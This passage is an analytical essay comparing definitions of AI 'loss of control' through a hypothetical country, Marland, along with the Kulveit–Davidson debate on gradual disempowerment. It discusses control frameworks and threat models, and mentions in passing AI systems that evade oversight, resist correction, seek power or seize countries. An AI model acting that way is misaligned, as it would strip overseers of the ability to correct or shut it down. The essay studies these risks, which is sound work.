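That section is mainly about individuals. Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, which requires values that are really one's own and the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on them. Marland's minister has her own values and sound judgement but lacks the opportunity, so she could count as lacking autonomy under this definition. But the section's evidence concerns people who lose skills, trust machines too readily or become emotionally dependent on chatbots, none of which describes her. Bengio and colleagues mention competition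 here as a pressure to adopt AI before anyone has studied its effects, and in the section on loss of control as a reason to spend less on safeguards. Neither section examines a country like Marland, where competition keeps everyone from reversing a decision they all understand.

### The same definition with the opposite result

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the second international report's definition word for word but reaches a different answer about gradual disempowerment. The paper is a plan for responding once AI systems have begun to operate outside human control. It divides the cases in which people could regain control at extreme cost into adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines people's control, and accidental loss of control, in which the cause is systemic or structural.

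Gruetzemacher gives three examples of the accidental group. AI systems may interact too fast for people to intervene. They may compete automatically for a scarce resource, such as energy, and exhaust it before anyone can react. Or people may depend on AI for so long that they lose survival skills or control over infrastructure, or become unable to decide collectively to switch the systems off. Gruetzemacher cites Kulveit and colleagues for this last example.

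Marland fits the part about collective decisions, because no one can get all the owners and competing governments to switch off their systems together. Its systems are "outside of anyone's control" if the phrase refers to all of them together, since no one is in charge of them all, but not if it refers to each system, since each has someone in charge. The definition refers to "one or more" systems, so it allows either reading. Bengio and colleagues add conditions that narrow the definition, and Gruetzemacher gives examples that widen it.

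Marland belongs in Gruetzemacher's "accidental" group because of the examples the paper lists, but it lacks the feature that makes the group useful for planning a response. The paper recommends circuit breakers for accidental cases, because the dynamics are supposed to stop once someone breaks the connections between systems. These are automatic interventions like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. They could plausibly work for two trading programs that drive each other's prices down. That is much less plausible for Marland, where the freight company could switch its system off for a week and would face the same competitor afterwards. "Accidental" is also an odd word for a series of handovers that owners and ministers each considered and approved.

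The 2025 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a statement by scientists from several countries, gives a similar definition, which Stix and colleagues quote. It describes advanced AI systems that "come to operate outside of human control" with no clear way for people to regain it. Scientists who use this wording have applied it broadly, both to people who passively cede control and to gradual changes in which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. They treat these changes as another route to the same outcome. Marland would qualify, although it is debatable whether its systems have gained the influence that its people lost, since the freight system sets prices but is no more able to defy the market than the shareholders are.

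Other researchers have moved toward a narrower definition. Gruetzemacher reports that in 2026 Whittlestone and Hobbs, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, proposed one based on misalignment, corrigibility (whether a system accepts correction) and empowerment. Marland's systems have plenty of power, but they follow their deployers' intentions and accept every correction.

### Leaving it out to keep a study manageable

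Some researchers exclude cases like Marland because their methods cannot handle them. Stix and colleagues wanted to give policymakers a usable scale of loss of control, which they built from scenarios other writers had described. They reviewed 130 works and kept only scenarios that passed three tests. A scenario had to (1) explain in some detail how events would lead to the outcome, (2) fit at least one of four published definitions, two of them from law or regulation, and (3) have an outcome concrete enough to estimate its economic cost. Forty scenarios passed the second test and twelve passed the third. Four of those twelve ended in human extinction, and the rest included blackouts, engineered pandemics and a war.

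They then graphed the twelve by severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), and derived three degrees. A deviation causes some harm but falls short of a national emergency, a threshold they set at about $1.4 billion, following a US government risk assessment. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain. Strict loss of control, such as extinction, is as severe and permanent as possible.

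In a footnote, Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their work because of its "uncertain nature". The exclusion reflects a limit of their method, not a judgement that disempowerment isn't loss of control. If Marland's economy has grown fourfold since the first handover, for example, an analyst who looks for lost output will find none. The estimated cost is then zero or even negative, and Marland ranks below a failed software update. It doesn't score high on persistence either, because Stix and colleagues found persistence hard to measure separately and used the same cost estimate for it as for severity. Their graph therefore can't show that a harm is permanent if its economic cost is low.

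Their broader argument does cover Marland. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access, permissions and capability to cause loss of control as soon as a catalyst appears. The catalyst can be misalignment or a malfunction. They expect economic and strategic incentives to push societies towards this state, much as competition pushed Marland. If Marland's systems are capable enough, the country is in a state of vulnerability but has not yet lost control. It would lose control when the borrowing system broke down or began to follow aims of its own. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the Marlanders would have little control left by then.

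Uuk and colleagues excluded passive and delegated routes from their review for different reasons. They began with four types of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished. Marland's freight system can illustrate them. Under explicit control, the owner orders a price cut of 2% and the system cuts every price by 2%. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and does not change prices in signed contracts. Under intention-based control, it infers that the owner wants to win back customers and cuts prices only where a competitor is cheaper. Under delegated control, it changes prices without waiting for an order because it predicts that the owner would approve.

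Uuk and colleagues say control is lost when implicit or intention-based control fails, so that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. They leave out explicit control because literal obedience can be dangerous. They also leave out delegated control, though they accept that handing all decisions to AI would lead to loss of control. They expect a system with that much freedom to pursue its own goals instead of following human commands or intentions. Marland's systems decide a great deal by themselves, but they still stop when their owners tell them to, so neither implicit nor intention-based control has failed.

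The choice of the developer's point of view also matters, because the company that built the borrowing system may be able to predict and steer it very well even though a minister cannot afford to switch it off. Marland's problem goes further than that of a user whose chatbot refuses a request. Even if the developer and the ministry agree on what to do and the system would comply, doing it can cost too much.

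Finally, Uuk and colleagues narrowed their review to AI systems that seek power without anyone intending it. They argue that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. This is reasonable, because a capable opponent can anticipate countermeasures. Marland faces market pressure rather than such an opponent, and a treaty among the competing governments might solve much of its problem. However, Uuk and colleagues compare resistant systems with unpredictable ones, and Marland's are predictable. Its position is hard to reverse because the pressure to delegate returns each time someone resists it, and a study of resistant machines cannot show how serious that is.

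### Control as staying within limits

Other industries use "loss of control" for things that have no aims. Stix and colleagues note that in aviation it can refer to an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry to the loss of a radioactive source. They found these meanings too varied to settle the question for AI, partly because an AI agent could itself cause the loss of control in a way that an aircraft cannot.

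Barrett and colleagues think safety engineering can offer more. They use a method that treats an organisation and its machines as a control system, in which a controller gives instructions, something carries them out, and sensors report the results. The controller must keep the system within limits called safety constraints. When the system leaves those limits, someone has lost control of it, even if no part is broken or hostile. Barrett and colleagues stress that each AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to a dangerous result.

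When this method is applied to Marland, the finance ministry is the controller and public borrowing is what it controls. If the constraint is that interest payments must stay below a tenth of the budget, the ministry is in control because of the AI system. If the constraint is that an elected government must be able to change how the country borrows and keep the change for a full term, the ministry has lost control. The machines and the interest rates are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on the constraint, and someone has to decide beforehand whether self-government is among the things to protect.

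Barrett and colleagues include large-scale harms such as economic collapse and authoritarian control among the losses to prevent, so their method covers more than accidents in the narrow sense. They also report a view that losing control of an AI is a psychological harm in itself. But they developed their framework for a simple system during normal operation, and they say it does not yet fully address systems with many AI agents or no single controller. An analyst can use it to examine the ministry, but they leave cases like Marland's whole economy, which nobody controls, for later work.

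The United Nations panel said in its preliminary report of July 2026 that nobody has yet made human oversight of AI agents measurable, with concrete expectations for intervention, reversibility and accountability. Marland lacks reversibility. But the panel treats this as a matter of oversight, and discusses loss of control separately, in terms of systems that evade oversight or might eventually outsmart people.

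Elsewhere the panel describes people losing control while the technology works. Countries that depend on AI models, cloud services and data from abroad can use the technology but risk "losing practical control" over the rules it follows and how well it suits local needs. Foreign companies and governments have the control in that case, so the example is closer to human power concentration than to Marland. The panel does not present it as loss of control over AI agents.

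### The definitions compared

The verdicts below apply each source's wording to Marland, which none of the authors considered.

| Source | Wording or scope | Is Marland loss of control? | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023 | People hand over important decisions and find it hard to take them back | Probably yes, though a heading refers to misaligned systems | Dependence on AI raises the cost of restoring human control |
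| First *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | Systems outside of anyone's control with "no clear path" back; active and passive kinds | Yes as the passive kind, if effective oversight has ended | Delegated decisions can become too complex or opaque to oversee |
| Singapore Consensus wording, 2025 | Advanced AI systems "come to operate outside of human control" | Yes, as some scientists apply it | Gradual change is another route to the same end |
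| Stix and colleagues, 2025 | Three degrees, by severity and persistence | Not assessed | Disempowerment is too uncertain for the method |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2025 | A system leaves its safety constraints | Yes, if self-government is one of the constraints | Hazards can arise while every AI works as trained |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Systems outside of anyone's control; regaining it "extremely costly or impossible" | Not under the three conditions; a footnote sets passive cases aside | Systems must have a harmful propensity; no reason given for the footnote |
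| Gruetzemacher, May 2026 | The same definition, divided into adversarial and accidental cases | Yes, as accidental | People may be unable to decide collectively to switch AI off |
| United Nations, July 2026 | Losing control of one or more AI agents | Unclear | The discussion of agents centres on systems that evade oversight |
| Uuk and colleagues, October 2026 | Developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system | No | Power-seeking systems are the most severe and least reversible case |

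## What control is and whether it can be lost when no one takes it

Chin and colleagues point out that most people who write about loss of control over AI never define control. There are at least two kinds. People control a machine when it does what they tell it to do. They control an outcome when they can bring it about and can change it if they change their minds. The two kinds usually go together, since people build machines to get outcomes, but people can lose either one and keep the other.

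Suppose a freight company runs 400 delivery drones, and one stops answering commands and flies out to sea. The company has lost control of that drone, but it still controls its deliveries, because it sends another drone and the parcel arrives the same day. The owner of an ordinary heater can have the opposite problem in a blizzard. The heater obeys its thermostat and runs at full power, but the room still gets colder. An engineer who tested only whether each device obeyed would reject the drone and approve the heater, even though only the heater's owner has lost control of the outcome.

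The two kinds of control are still connected. If all 400 drones flew out to sea, the company would lose its deliveries as well. In most of the AI scenarios that people fear, humans would likewise lose both kinds of control.

### Four requirements for control

Chin and colleagues define control in terms of outcomes, as setting plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieving them. The definition also requires that achieving the goals is not a foregone conclusion, so someone who wants the sun to rise doesn't control the sunrise, even though it happens every day. The winner of a fair lottery doesn't control the lottery either, because they couldn't reliably win again.

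They also write this as a function. Let *g* be a goal and *s* a system for pursuing it, which can be a machine, an organisation or a mixture of the two. Then *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. People are in control of a goal if *f* is "yes" for at least one system available to them. If the freight company's shareholders want prices that keep their customers, *f* is "yes" for the AI system. If they want human managers to set such prices, *f* isn't "yes" for any system available to them. Control is therefore relative to a party and a goal, and nobody can say whether Marland is in control without specifying both.

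Chin and colleagues argue that control has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working control loop, in which they repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. And the goals of the parts they rely on, such as departments, employees or machines, must fit the overall goal. If any of these requirements isn't met, people lose at least some control.

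In Marland's case, the party is its citizens and the goal is self-government. Marlanders can set goals, since they vote and pass shareholder resolutions, but changing course is harder. Chin and colleagues describe an organisation that buys an expensive AI system and then hesitates to adopt new goals because replacing the system would cost too much. Marland's obstacle is different, since its systems would accept new goals at once, but the effect is similar because every political party that wins an election ends up with nearly the same budget.

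The control loop works well inside each organisation but less well for the country as a whole. The minister notices the interest bill, decides to restore the borrowing system and does so. But voters learn about the economy from stories that AI systems choose to attract an audience, and nobody can intervene in every firm and every competing government at once.

Marland fails most clearly on capacity. Chin and colleagues take this requirement from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Marland's disturbance is a competitor who borrows more cheaply or carries freight for less, and the only response that works is to delegate as well. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. A heater may be powerful enough for a blizzard but still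 leave the room cold because its owner has capped it to save fuel. Similarly, Marland's ministry could borrow through its officials but won't accept the higher cost. If the officials retire and nobody trains successors, it will no longer be able to borrow that way at all.

Chin and colleagues call two goals aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned if pursuing one puts the other at risk. In Marland, the freight system's goals are aligned with the company's. The misaligned part is the company, whose goals put self-government at risk because each company that automates puts pressure on the rest to do the same.

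By this account, Marlanders have lost control over how their country is run, mainly because they lack the capacity, but they still control how cheaply it moves freight and borrows money.

### Control as responsiveness, and three kinds of disempowerment

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven start from responsibility instead. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, they propose two conditions for such control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to relevant human reasons and relevant facts. A weapon that fires at a surrendering soldier as readily as at an attacking one fails this condition. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it. Someone who presses a button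 without understanding the machine does not provide meaningful control.

Marland's borrowing system meets both conditions. It responds to the ministry's reasons, including any reason to stop, and the minister understands it and is responsible for it. But if "the system" means all the firms, ministries and machines together, it meets neither condition. The citizens' wish to govern themselves has almost no effect on what the whole does, and nobody is responsible for all of it. The result for Marland therefore depends on what counts as the system, as it does under several of the official definitions.

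By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the heater is under meaningful human control during the blizzard, because it responds to its owner's reasons and the owner understands it. But the owner has lost control of the temperature by Chin and colleagues' definition. The first account is better suited to deciding who should answer for a machine's actions, and the second to judging what people can still achieve.

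Chin and colleagues also compare their idea of lost control with the work of the philosopher Adam Bales, who in 2024 distinguished three ways in which AI could disempower people. In domination, AI systems exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get things they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future.

No machine gives Marlanders orders, so nothing dominates them. Incapacitation fits their situation best, although the machines undermine people's power only because the machines' owners compete. Disenfranchisement fits if the key role that machines must play is making most of the decisions, but not if it is choosing the direction, because people set the machines' targets. Of the three, only domination clearly requires that someone or something gains power over people.

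### The case for including Marland

People who want to count Marland as loss of control can combine Chin and colleagues' definition with Kulveit and colleagues' mechanism:

1. People are in control when they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them.
2. People collectively have some control in this sense today.
3. Handing decisions to AI can remove it, even if people keep the right to take the decisions back.
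4. This control can disappear without passing to an AI system or to other people.
5. Losing control therefore does not require that anyone gains it.

*Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, an essay that builds on Kulveit and colleagues, similarly concludes that people could lose control of how their civilisation runs even if no rogue superintelligence conquers them.

It is plausible that control can be lost when no one takes it. A driver who skids on ice loses control of the car, and nobody else gains it. Even the second international report, which describes systems "outside of anyone's control", allows for a loss of this kind. But Marland's machines still do what they are told, whereas the skidding car no longer responds to its driver. Someone who thinks that control over AI means obedience can therefore accept the conclusion and still deny that Marland is a case of lost control. The argument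 counts Marland as one only because it defines control as the ability to achieve goals, so its application to Marland depends on whether that definition is a good one.

### Whether the definition covers too much

Chin and colleagues write that people lose control all the time: they miss trains, companies damage goods, governments lose elections and societies suffer epidemics. They consider this breadth a strength of their account, because it shows that total control is an illusion and directs attention to whether people can recover. But the breadth is a problem for a government that wants to know how worried to be about AI, because a category that includes missed trains does not distinguish dangers from ordinary mishaps.

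The obvious way to narrow the category is to count only cases in which AI helps deprive a whole society, or humanity, of control over something very important. This would exclude missed trains but still include Marland. Some would also require the loss to be irreversible, which would exclude Marland as long as a treaty with its competitors could restore self-government. None of these restrictions follows from the definition. They reflect what people value and what they want an assessment for, and someone who prefers a narrower category is equally free to require that an AI system disobeyed.

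The definition may also cover too little. Since it requires only attainable goals, people can stay in control by giving up goals they can no longer achieve. Suppose the next finance minister has never wanted officials to run the borrowing, and sets only goals that the AI system can meet. She always achieves them, so she counts as fully in control, although she has no more say over the budget than her predecessor.

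Chin and colleagues offer a partial answer by arranging goals in a hierarchy with a person's ideals at the top. If the new minister still values self-government, her modest daily goals no longer serve her ideals, and she has lost control at the higher level. But the hierarchy doesn't reveal a loss if she has stopped valuing self-government. A better test might compare the range of goals that people could achieve before and after they delegated. Marland, however, has lost the ability to govern itself but can afford things it once could not, so someone would still have to judge which goals matter more.

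### Humanity's control before AI

People can lose control only if they once had it, and Chin and colleagues cite Lee (2021) for the argument that they never did. They also discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who think that outsiders can only disturb a complex social system, not command it. Chin and colleagues reply that Watson and Brezovec still recommend observing such systems and shaping the conditions in which they operate, which is much of what they themselves mean by control.

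Chin and colleagues concede that humanity is an odd candidate for being in control, because it has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop. But it has sometimes acted as if it had such a loop. Scientists noticed that chemicals called CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them and enforced the ban, and the layer is gradually recovering. This is a good example of control, though conditions were favourable because few companies made CFCs and substitutes were available. Chin and colleagues also mention the Kyoto Protocol as a goal that much of humanity set together, yet global greenhouse gas emissions kept rising for decades after governments signed it. The record suggests that humanity has had control over some goals some of the time.

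Kulveit and colleagues rely less on such deliberate choices than on the influence people have because institutions need them. They argue that even states that committed genocide depended on people and would eventually have collapsed if they had failed to support people's basic needs. This dependence limits how bad things can get, but nobody set that limit as a goal, and people under a brutal regime can't use it to choose their future. Much of what humanity stands to lose may therefore be protection it never had to plan for, along with a smaller amount of control.

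Kulveit and colleagues also cite a more sceptical view of the past. Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that economic and military competition constrain how societies turn out on a large scale, even if everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices for a while. If so, competition was already steering much of history, and Marland has less control to lose than it seems.

The claim that people have some control to lose is much easier to defend for smaller groups. Marland's finance ministry used to be able to change how it borrowed and make the change last, and now it can't. The argument is weakest for humanity as a whole, which is a problem for applying it to existential risk.

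### Delegation that people can take back

Delegation is often a way of being in control. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who uses a dog to move a flock instead of directing each sheep. They also cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who argues that more control in one place tends to mean less in another. For example, a manager who dictates every step to a team of researchers may get worse research. If every delegated decision counted as lost control, we would have to say that the best-run organisations have the least control.

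It therefore matters whether people can take decisions back. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it reduced its staff. It later admitted that it had gone too far and started hiring again. Klarna could correct its mistake and stay in business, so it makes sense to say that it was in control of its customer service throughout, or at least regained control quickly.

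Marland's minister has the same right as Klarna's managers, and her system responds to orders just as promptly, but she may have to reverse her decision. Suppose borrowing through officials costs the state an extra 2 billion a year. The minister can keep the system cancelled if the budget has 3 billion to spare, but she has to restore it if there is only half a billion. The system and her legal authority are the same in both cases, so neither explains why she has a real choice only in the first. A right to recall a decision gives control over outcomes only if people can bear the consequences of using it.

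One objection is that everything has a cost. Most governments cannot afford to abolish income tax, yet nobody says they have lost control of their tax inspectors. This comparison is a good one, and it favours those who use "control over AI" to mean only that AI obeys. Those who would count Marland as a loss of control can reply that its government used to have an affordable alternative and lost it through delegation. They still have to accept that control comes in degrees, because there is no amount of extra interest at which the minister suddenly loses it.

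Each organisation is also unable to take decisions back on its own. As in the delegation game, Marland's freight companies and their competitors could return to human managers together, but they have no way of deciding to do so. Chin and colleagues say that a government that cannot convene has lost the ability to set goals even though it still exists. Marland and its competitors are in a similar position, except that they have never convened.

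### Handing decisions to a better decision-maker

Tom Davidson accepts that people may hand over most decisions but questions whether this is a loss. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, he describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that aligned AI could deal with complex problems much better. He says that handing decisions to it could "increase our effective control of the situation", and that refusing could be a grave mistake. Separately, he thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend on either misaligned AI or power concentrated among humans.

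Chin and colleagues' definition gives Davidson considerable support. If control means reliably achieving goals, people gain control when they delegate to something more reliable than themselves. Suppose Marland's officials used to misjudge how much water to release from its dams, and towns flooded every few years. Now an AI system runs the dams, no human opens the gates, and the floods have stopped. Residents can still vote for a higher or lower water level, and the system carries out their decision without forcing them to reverse it. They have more control over the river than before.

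The borrowing system also achieves its goal more reliably than the officials did. But Marlanders cannot choose, at least not for long, to pay more interest and have people run the borrowing. Delegation increased their control over the river because they could still change the goal, including the goal of leaving the work to a machine. They lost that ability when they delegated the borrowing. Whether Davidson is right about a particular case therefore depends on whether people can still change the goal, as well as on how competent and well-meaning the AI is.

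Davidson might not think this matters much. He compares human decision-making in a world of advanced AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and writes that what matters is whether decisions are good for humans or are what humans would have wanted. A child with a wise guardian may well be better off than one who decides everything alone, and may reach more of her own goals. But the guardian is still in charge, and most people expect to outgrow needing a guardian. Davidson and those who worry about Marland could agree about everything AI would do for people and still disagree about whether it is important for people to decide for themselves.

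The term "control" cannot settle that disagreement. Chin and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Sven Nyholm's point that being in control is not always good. Control over oneself usually is, but control over other people can be a form of slavery. So someone who calls Marland a loss of control still needs to show that the loss is bad.

### Control that passes to nobody

Chin and colleagues describe a small example of control disappearing. Two Amazon sellers each used a program to set the price of the same book, and the programs reacted to each other until the price passed $23 million, which made a sale impossible. Neither seller wanted this or gained control over the other. Both sellers and Amazon had lost control of the price, while each program kept applying its owner's rule. However, a seller who noticed could correct the price by hand. Marland's shareholders tried to do the same with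 their managers but could not sustain it.

People can also lose control because they are overwhelmed. Chin and colleagues note that fake evidence takes few resources to produce with AI but many to check, which could leave courts unable to examine everything they receive. Such a court would lose some of its ability to reach correct verdicts, without the people who submitted the fakes gaining the power to decide cases.

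The claim is weaker when people measure influence as a share, as in relative disempowerment. Shares add up to 100%, so if people direct a smaller share of the economy, something else must direct more. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that people may in effect hand a great deal of power to AI systems. In those versions of their scenario, it would be misleading to say nobody gains.

Marland is different because its freight system directs a lot of money, but only towards targets that its owners chose. The system has no goals of its own, so it can't have become better at achieving them, and it is no more able than the shareholders to keep both human managers and customers. By Chin and colleagues' definition, a system that makes more decisions but only pursues goals other people set for it has gained influence over events without being in control of them.

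### The British monarchy

Britain's monarchs are comparable to Marland's ministers because they kept their title and lost most of their power. Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, used the example in a reply to Davidson, who had asked how the people in charge of states could lose power if their AI systems were aligned. Officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. At first, the king had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. The tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King now has little say over what it collects or how the money is spent. Kulveit suggests that AI systems could similarly earn income in the name of human owners who have little influence over how the systems earn it or what happens to it.

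Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament, and his opponents beheaded him. James II tried again and was overthrown, and the king installed in his place gave up most royal powers. The American colonies broke away by force, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. In this account, later British kings gave up the rest of their power peacefully because they had seen what happened to those who refused. The AI equivalent would be machines violently seizing some countries and others then surrendering, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

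The objection is convincing about how the monarchy's decline began, but it explains less about what the monarchy became. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since Queen Anne in 1708, though the power to do so still exists. A king who used it today would cause a constitutional crisis and probably lose. He resembles Marland's minister, who can cancel the borrowing system but cannot make the cancellation last, except that other people would deliberately stop the king, whereas the minister's obstacle is the financial cost. One country's history also can't show whether the peaceful part of the decline would have happened without the earlier violence.

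A commenter in the same discussion suggested a version of the story that fits Kulveit and colleagues better. In this version, most of the best writers were commoners, and many argued for giving more power to the people. Some of the kings and aristocrats who read them were persuaded and gave up power. If AI systems came to write most of what people read, they could similarly persuade people to hand over power. But the commenter thought persuasion mattered less than the threat of revolution, and added that people who prefer pro-human writing could pay other AI systems to produce it.

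Even without the violence, the monarchy would be a poor example of control that passes to nobody. Parliament and its ministers gained most of what the kings lost, and the tax collectors now answer to them. The King has lost control of the officials as well as the outcomes, so both sides in the dispute about Marland can agree that he lost control. Britain would be like Marland only if the tax collectors still obeyed the King exactly, but neither he nor Parliament could give them a different order without unacceptable harm.

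## Whether the AI systems in these scenarios are really aligned

Marland's people lost their influence even though every AI system did what its deployers wanted. Tom Davidson doubts this combination is likely. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing versions of such a scenario either rely on misaligned AI or leave power with a small group of people. He sees gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at those two risks, but doubts it is an important risk of its own. If he is right, few real countries will resemble Marland, and it matters much less whether we call its condition loss of control.

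Kulveit and another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in the discussion under his post. They disagree with some of his forecasts, and they also use the word "aligned" differently from how he does.

### Four meanings of "aligned"

Suppose an employee of a Marland news company tells the company's AI system to get as many clicks as possible. The system puts a headline about a secret plot above a report on a routine budget meeting. Clicks and advertising revenue double, and readers understand the budget less than before. The system breaks no law, and it would stop if the company told it to.

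The system is aligned to its user's instruction because the employee asked for clicks and got them. It would have been misaligned in this sense if it had faked the clicks with bots.

The system is also aligned to the company that deploys it, as long as the company wants profit and clicks bring profit. If the company lost subscribers faster than it gained advertisers, the system could follow the instruction perfectly and still harm the company.

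The company's chief executive is a former political reporter who finds the headlines shameful. She doesn't change the system because the shareholders would replace her if revenue fell. The system is misaligned with her if it is judged by what she would like to publish. One could reply that she would rather keep her job than improve the headlines, so the system does what she wants on balance. Whether it is aligned with her depends on which of these wishes counts.

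Most people would call the system misaligned with humanity, or at least with the people of Marland, because citizens need to know how the state spends their money.

| Aligned to | Verdict on the clickbait system | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | Aligned | The system fakes the clicks |
| The deploying organisation | Aligned | Subscribers leave and profits fall |
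| Its human head | Misaligned with what she would like to publish | She stops caring about the headlines |
| Humanity | Misaligned | Readers end up better informed |

Kulveit's position depends on what "aligned" means. In his reply to Davidson, he says the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment need neither misalignment nor power concentration if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He accepts that they do need misalignment if an aligned AI has to carry out what humanity would want after learning more and thinking longer.

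Davidson disagrees even when "aligned" is used in the modest sense. If AI systems settled such conflicts as well as a fairly competent person, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than he does about power-seeking AI. So the two of them disagree about what would happen, and a shared definition would not settle that.

The co-authors also hold different views. The other co-author who replied thinks "relying on misalignment" is a very weak condition, because today's systems are not aligned and the dynamics have already begun. David Duvenaud, also a co-author, has described gradual disempowerment as perhaps a subset or an extension of alignment. Someone who agrees with them can take the risk seriously without believing that a purely structural case will ever occur.

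### Who receives the income

Davidson's first premise is about money. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but he expects some to keep owning capital, which AI systems can invest for them with superhuman skill. If the AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to the human owners of capital. He adds that competition doesn't require anyone to give AI systems property, because an owner can let an AI make as much money as possible without checking on it.

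Davidson thinks AI systems would find it hard to save even if they earned wages. Suppose a copy of a system earns 12 a month and costs 10 to run. People would make more copies until competition pushed earnings down to about 10, leaving almost nothing to save. Governments could also tax whatever remained at more than half. A commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, companies could never grow, yet some earn more than their costs for decades because they are large or have many users. Davidson conceded that AI wages would probably not fall all the way to the cost of computing, but he expects them to come close.

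Marland's AI systems own nothing, so the case depends on what their owners can do with the income. Suppose the freight company earns 100 million a year and has to reinvest 97 million to keep up with its competitor. The shareholders cannot choose how the company runs, but they can still spend the remaining 3 million on whatever they like, including a campaign for a treaty. Marland is a purely structural case only if such sums are too small to change the country's course. That condition is hard to meet because, as Davidson can fairly point out, a few people in most economies have far more than 3 million to spend.

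Kulveit replied that owners keep their income only if the state enforces their property rights. Davidson asked why this would be new, since property already depends entirely on the state. A commenter who answered on Kulveit's behalf compared a worker, who can still earn a living if she loses her savings, with a pensioner, who may starve if he loses his pension. The comparison explains why losing wages makes people more vulnerable, but it doesn't show that a state would take their property.

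It also helps explain why citizens might spend their lives competing for the government's favour. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Duvenaud suggested that many people living on a basic income could in effect become full-time activists, because persuading the government to give their group more would be the only way to get ahead. So that people don't depend on a yearly decision like this, Davidson suggests giving everyone a one-time grant of capital, funded by taxes on AI, and requiring them by law to invest it and spend only the interest. A later government could still repeal that law, but it would have to take something from people rather than just not renew a payment.

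The commenter who spoke for Kulveit raised another obstacle, that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good their financial advice. Another commenter asked why this would benefit AI systems, which would face at least the same restrictions. Davidson's answer is more persuasive here. He argues that such rules favour the people who are allowed to invest, and so concentrate power among humans.

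### Where people's wishes come from

Davidson's second premise is that people who keep their money also keep their influence over culture. AI systems may produce nearly everything people read and watch, but people still choose what to pay for. He grants that some products exploit psychological weaknesses, but he expects people who fall for them to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy the people who are flourishing. An ideology that calls for human death would have trouble finding customers, since people strongly want to live.

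Kulveit thinks this treats preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. A company that supplies most of a country's films, jokes and news influences what its customers will want next year. He points to anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no money, that influence right-wing debate in the United States, including the views of some extremely rich people. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce culture and could therefore direct them. But ownership gives little protection if the owners compete for attention. The commenter who replied for Kulveit noted that people already produce clickbait for money, and expected shareholders to own companies that produce it with AI.

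The clickbait company's shareholders own the system, and it obeys the company. They may not like the headlines, but the system's output still shapes what they and their neighbours want to read. So Kulveit's argument can work without misalignment in the first two senses. His example is less helpful for judging whether people would lose power. Rich people who pick up ideas from anonymous accounts stay rich, and Davidson suspects that ideas would spread less well if they seriously damaged the influence of the people who hold them.

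Duvenaud worries about ideas that would make people a low priority. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he imagines that the resources that keep one person alive could instead support perhaps millions of simulated beings that seem more sympathetic and morally superior. Looking after "legacy" humans might then seem irresponsible. This depends on people believing that the simulated beings' lives matter and giving that belief more weight than their own survival.

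### Whether a few leaders could stop it

Davidson finds it hardest to see how the most powerful people could lose out. By his count, a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If alignment works, these people can have truthful assistants that are much cleverer than they are and will warn them of a coming catastrophe. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, as it did for North and South in the delegation game. Even in the worst case, Davidson imagines that they could sit in a bunker while their AI systems compete, and decide later how to use the winnings.

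Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people control such organisations. He thinks the person officially in charge often serves the institution more than it serves them. The clickbait company's chief executive is in this position. Kulveit expects an institution's AI systems to be aligned to the institution too. He sees two options for a government. Its AI systems can serve the state as a whole, in which case officials end up approving whatever the systems propose. Or they can serve one person, such as the president, but this would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and both officials and citizens would resist it.

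Davidson asked why people in office would not notice what was happening and change the systems' goals, and why a system aligned to the state would not pursue the state's official goals, such as protecting its people. A state's AI could rightly refuse a president's private wishes and still obey a new law from parliament, so people would remain in charge through parliament. Kulveit's first option leads to disempowerment only if something, such as the interest bill in Marland, also keeps parliament from making laws that last.

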